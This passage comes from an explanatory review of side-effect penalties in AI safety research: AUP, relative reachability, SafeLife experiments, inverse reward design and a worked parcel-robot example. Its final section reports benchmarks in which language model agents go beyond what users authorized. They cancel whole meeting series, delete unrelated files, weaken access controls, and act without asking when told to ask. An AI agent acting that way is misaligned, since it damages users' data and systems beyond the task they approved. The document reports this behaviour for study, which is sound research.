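The failures fit the theory, but they don't show that AUP's measure is better than relative reachability. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it uses a stepwise baseline and also penalizes gains. In Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 experiments, both measures did well with the stepwise baseline, but a third, older measure failed to keep a box out of a corner whichever baseline it used. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues chose the strength that performed best by the designer's true preferences, which a designer normally couldn't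 do.

The 2020 method rewards an agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, counting only those it could also have completed if it had done nothing. In a deterministic environment, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. Agents using the exact reward avoided side effects and interference in every test small enough for that reward to be calculated. A neural network approximation was less reliable. In the largest grid, where agents had to avoid trapping three boxes, they averaged 1.04 side effects per episode with the approximation and 3 without any penalty.

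SafeLife provides a harder test. It is a set of games built on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules create complicated patterns of living and dead cells. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports that agents trained only on the task reward performed well but caused large side effects. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, added an AUP penalty with a single auxiliary reward, produced by a small network that compressed each view of the game into one number. The side-effect score measured damage to green cells, which the task reward ignored. Results relative to the same algorithm without a penalty were:

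| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

This is encouraging for such a simple penalty, although Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on. In a second set of runs on the first task, AUP caused just over half the side effects of the unpenalized agent, a smaller improvement than in the table. With a strong enough penalty, the agent stopped moving. The score compares the green cells with how they would have developed without the agent, so an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score.

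They also tried a penalty for every cell that differed from its state at the start of the game. In the second and third tasks, the agent caused fewer side effects with this penalty than with AUP but earned less reward. In the last task, it usually earned no reward, a weakness expected of a starting-state baseline when much of the change has nothing to do with the agent.

### How far the resemblance goes

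Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans write side-effect penalties in the general form

specified reward − λ × (distance from a baseline)

The worst-case planner for inverse reward design has the same form, with the training feature counts as the baseline. Designers need both kinds of penalty because the reward they write leaves out most of what matters. Both also depend on the description of the world, and neither will protect the garden hose if that description omits it.

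The reasons for trusting training outcomes and inaction as baselines are different. Training outcomes are a sensible baseline if the designer saw them and found them acceptable. Krakovna and colleagues say in their 2020 paper that inaction represents what happens by default, which may be bad, although the agent doesn't cause it. Marklund and colleagues similarly note that work on side effects uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge whether performance is good enough.

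Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, connect side effects to reward uncertainty directly. They assume that the agent learns the true reward later, with probability *p* at each step. Until then, its best policy maximizes the discounted sum of

(1 − *p*) × (average reward) + *p* × (average optimal value)

with both averages taken over the possible true rewards. The second term is what the agent could achieve from its current state once it knew the goal, so it favors keeping options open. If nobody will ever correct the agent, *p* is zero and the term disappears. Keeping options open is therefore a good response to uncertainty when a correction is likely. A worst-case planner for inverse reward design expects no correction and needs an outcome that is acceptable under every candidate reward.

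They tested AUP by revealing the true reward after ten steps, using 1,000 random rewards in each of two gridworlds. AUP did better than an agent without a penalty on 78% of the rewards in the crate world, but on only 49% in the world with the pacing person, and they were unsure why. They acknowledged that they had not derived AUP from the theory, in which an agent benefits from gaining abilities, whereas AUP penalizes those gains.

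### Four situations

The parcel robot example shows where the two kinds of penalty differ. Suppose the robot's novelty penalty is 10 per unit of change from the training counts in each feature whose weight is uncertain. Its side-effect penalty is β times relative reachability, with γ = 1 and a stepwise baseline. For simplicity, suppose each object has two conditions, so an irreversible change to one object puts half of all arrangements out of reach.

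| Situation | What the robot does | Count in training | Novelty penalty | Side-effect penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless new terrain | Crosses two cells of rubber matting | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Irreversible harm absent from training | Smashes an urn | 0 | 10 | 0.5β |
| Irreversible harm common in training | Crushes one seedling per trip | 1 | 0 | 0.5β |
| Planned irreversible improvement | Fills a pothole with concrete | 1 | 0 | 0.5β |

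The novelty penalty makes the robot give up a harmless shortcut across the matting. Relative reachability allows the shortcut, because the robot can cross the matting and come back. AUP would add a small penalty for movement, as in the detour around the vase.

Both penalties protect the urn, but for different reasons. The novelty penalty would be zero if the robot had smashed an urn on every training trip, while the side-effect penalty would be zero if the urn were rubber and only fell over, because the robot could stand it up again.

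The two penalties differ most clearly in how they handle the seedlings. The designer may have watched the robot reach the door in training without noticing that it crushed seedlings on the way. A novelty penalty treats this damage as part of the safe baseline. So does a penalty for departing from the states a base policy visits, if the base policy also crushes seedlings. The side-effect penalty applies no matter how many seedlings the robot crushed in training.

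The side-effect penalty discourages filling the pothole, which the designer wants, so the task reward has to outweigh the penalty. Suppose crushing a seedling saves the robot time worth 1, and filling the pothole earns 5. The robot spares the seedlings if β is above 2 and fills the pothole if β is below 10. If filling it earned only 0.5, no single β would produce both results. The novelty penalty for filling the pothole is zero because the robot filled one in training. It would also apply if the designer had planned the repair but never included it in training.

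Temporary harm shows the opposite pattern from the seedlings. The first time the robot blocks a doorway for an hour, the novelty penalty applies if some feature records the blockage, but the relative reachability penalty with γ = 1 is zero because the robot can still move away.

### Why inverse reward design can claim to avoid side effects

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe driving into lava as a negative side effect, a term they use for bad behavior that results when a reward leaves out something important. Their example is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot about his food and family. By this definition, inverse reward design reduced side effects in Lavaland. The harm there came from terrain that was missing from training, so avoiding unfamiliar terrain also avoided the harm.

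Penalties for side effects and penalties for novelty are no longer the same once the harm occurs in training. Krakovna et al. (2018) point out that inverse reward design assumes the written reward is correct for the training environment, so it doesn't prevent side effects that a wrong reward already causes there.

A side-effect penalty would not necessarily have kept the robot out of the lava. If lava destroys the robot, nearly every state becomes unreachable and the penalty is close to its maximum. But if the robot can drive across and return, the relative reachability penalty with γ = 1 is zero, even if the designer very much wants the robot to stay out.

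### Using both

Adding the two penalties would protect both the urn and the seedlings, but the robot would still avoid the matting and would fill the pothole only if the reward were large enough. Applying a penalty only when both are positive would allow the matting and the pothole but leave the seedlings unprotected.

A better way may be to make side effects part of the robot's beliefs about the true reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes an agent that is uncertain about its reward and starts out believing that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a side-effect penalty as a prior for a learned reward. Evidence from the designer could then override the prior. For example, if the designer chose a reward that led the robot to fill potholes when it could have left them alone, filling them is probably good.

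The zero point still matters in the seedling example. Suppose the prior gives each crushed seedling a weight of −10, and every training route crushes one. The designer's choice of reward then gives no evidence about this weight, so inference leaves it unchanged. But if the robot measures outcomes relative to the training counts, crushing another seedling on a new trip scores 0, because it matches training. Relative to the initial state, it scores −10. To penalize the crushing, the robot would have to measure irreversible changes relative to inaction, even if it measured other features relative to training. If some training routes avoided the seedlings, inference may change the weight, because the designer's oversight would count as evidence that crushing them is acceptable.

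Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans suggest treating a high side-effect penalty as a reason to ask the designer for feedback. Asking seems especially useful when one of the two penalties is high and the other is low. Asking about the seedlings could reveal a mistake in the training behavior, and asking about the matting could keep the robot from avoiding it forever. These combinations appear to be untested.

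### Criticisms of side-effect penalties

If a car's controller does nothing on a highway, the car will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that on a winding road, a crash is the default outcome at every moment, so a stepwise penalty may not discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better default, but a designer would have to define it for that task. The 2020 paper replies that a baseline only has to separate what the agent causes from what it doesn't. That is reasonable for a cleaning robot but less convincing for an agent already responsible for keeping something safe.

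In a chaotic environment, almost any action changes almost everything. A robot that moves around may eventually alter the weather, and an agent that predicts consequences accurately will foresee this. If the penalty counts every difference, the agent will do nothing unless the penalty is too weak to prevent real damage. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular futures. A robot that changes which days are rainy, but not how often it rains, would then receive only a small penalty. They knew of no method that did this.

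In their chemical plant example, the penalty depends on the mass of waste, so the agent may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger mass of harmless oxygen. Changing the strength of the penalty doesn't help, because a kilogram of poison and a kilogram of oxygen still receive the same penalty. The penalty also discourages unexpected benefits, such as capturing carbon dioxide at no cost. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalizes only negative effects, which the agent identifies by estimating the value of imagined situations. This helps if the estimates are right, but someone has to supply or learn those values, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

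Most of these methods also protect the agent's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticizes both AUP and the future-task method for this. For example, a robot that locks a room and keeps the key can still reach every state it could reach before, while the person outside can't get in. The paper instead proposes limiting harm to others first and letting the agent pursue its own objective within that limit. This addresses the problem more directly, but it requires a way to recognize that harm.

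The strength of the penalty is hard to choose safely. Turner and colleagues (2019) suggest that a designer could start with a strong penalty and weaken it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans reply that the useful range may be so narrow that a single step turns an agent that does nothing into an unsafe one. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the strength during use to keep harm near a chosen rate, which requires someone to detect the harm and tolerate some of it.

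### Side effects of language model agents

Language model agents now edit files, send emails and change calendars, so side effects have become a practical concern. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) studies coding agents that complete a harmless request but also cause damage, for example by deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. It calls this "harmful success" and warns that users may miss the damage because the task appears to have gone well.

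*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents go beyond what a user authorized. It tests 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the benchmark lists the changes the user authorized, and a program checks every change the agent makes against this list. If a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a series and it also cancels the whole series, the second cancellation counts as a side effect.

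Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of successful ones. The second figure overstates how often agents damage something while completing a task, because it includes 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, where the agent was supposed to ask a question. These tasks had no goal to check, so every run counted as successful, even when the agent guessed. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change, which is still a lot for agents that handle many requests a day.

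On the ambiguous tasks, agents acted without asking 38.8% of the time, although they were instructed to ask. Unauthorized changes were about twice as common when the records were linked, as in a recurring meeting or an email with a related support ticket. The models differed more in side effects than in task completion. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each completed about 88% of tasks, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced both, so the pattern is more informative than the exact rates.

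An authorization list would handle both the seedlings and the pothole correctly. It would forbid crushing plants, even if the robot often did so in training, and allow the repair the designer planned. It also doesn't depend on inaction being safe. But someone has to write a list for every task, which is practical for a benchmark and much harder for an open-ended assistant. The check also ignores severity, so an unnecessary comment on a ticket counts the same as canceling a year of meetings.
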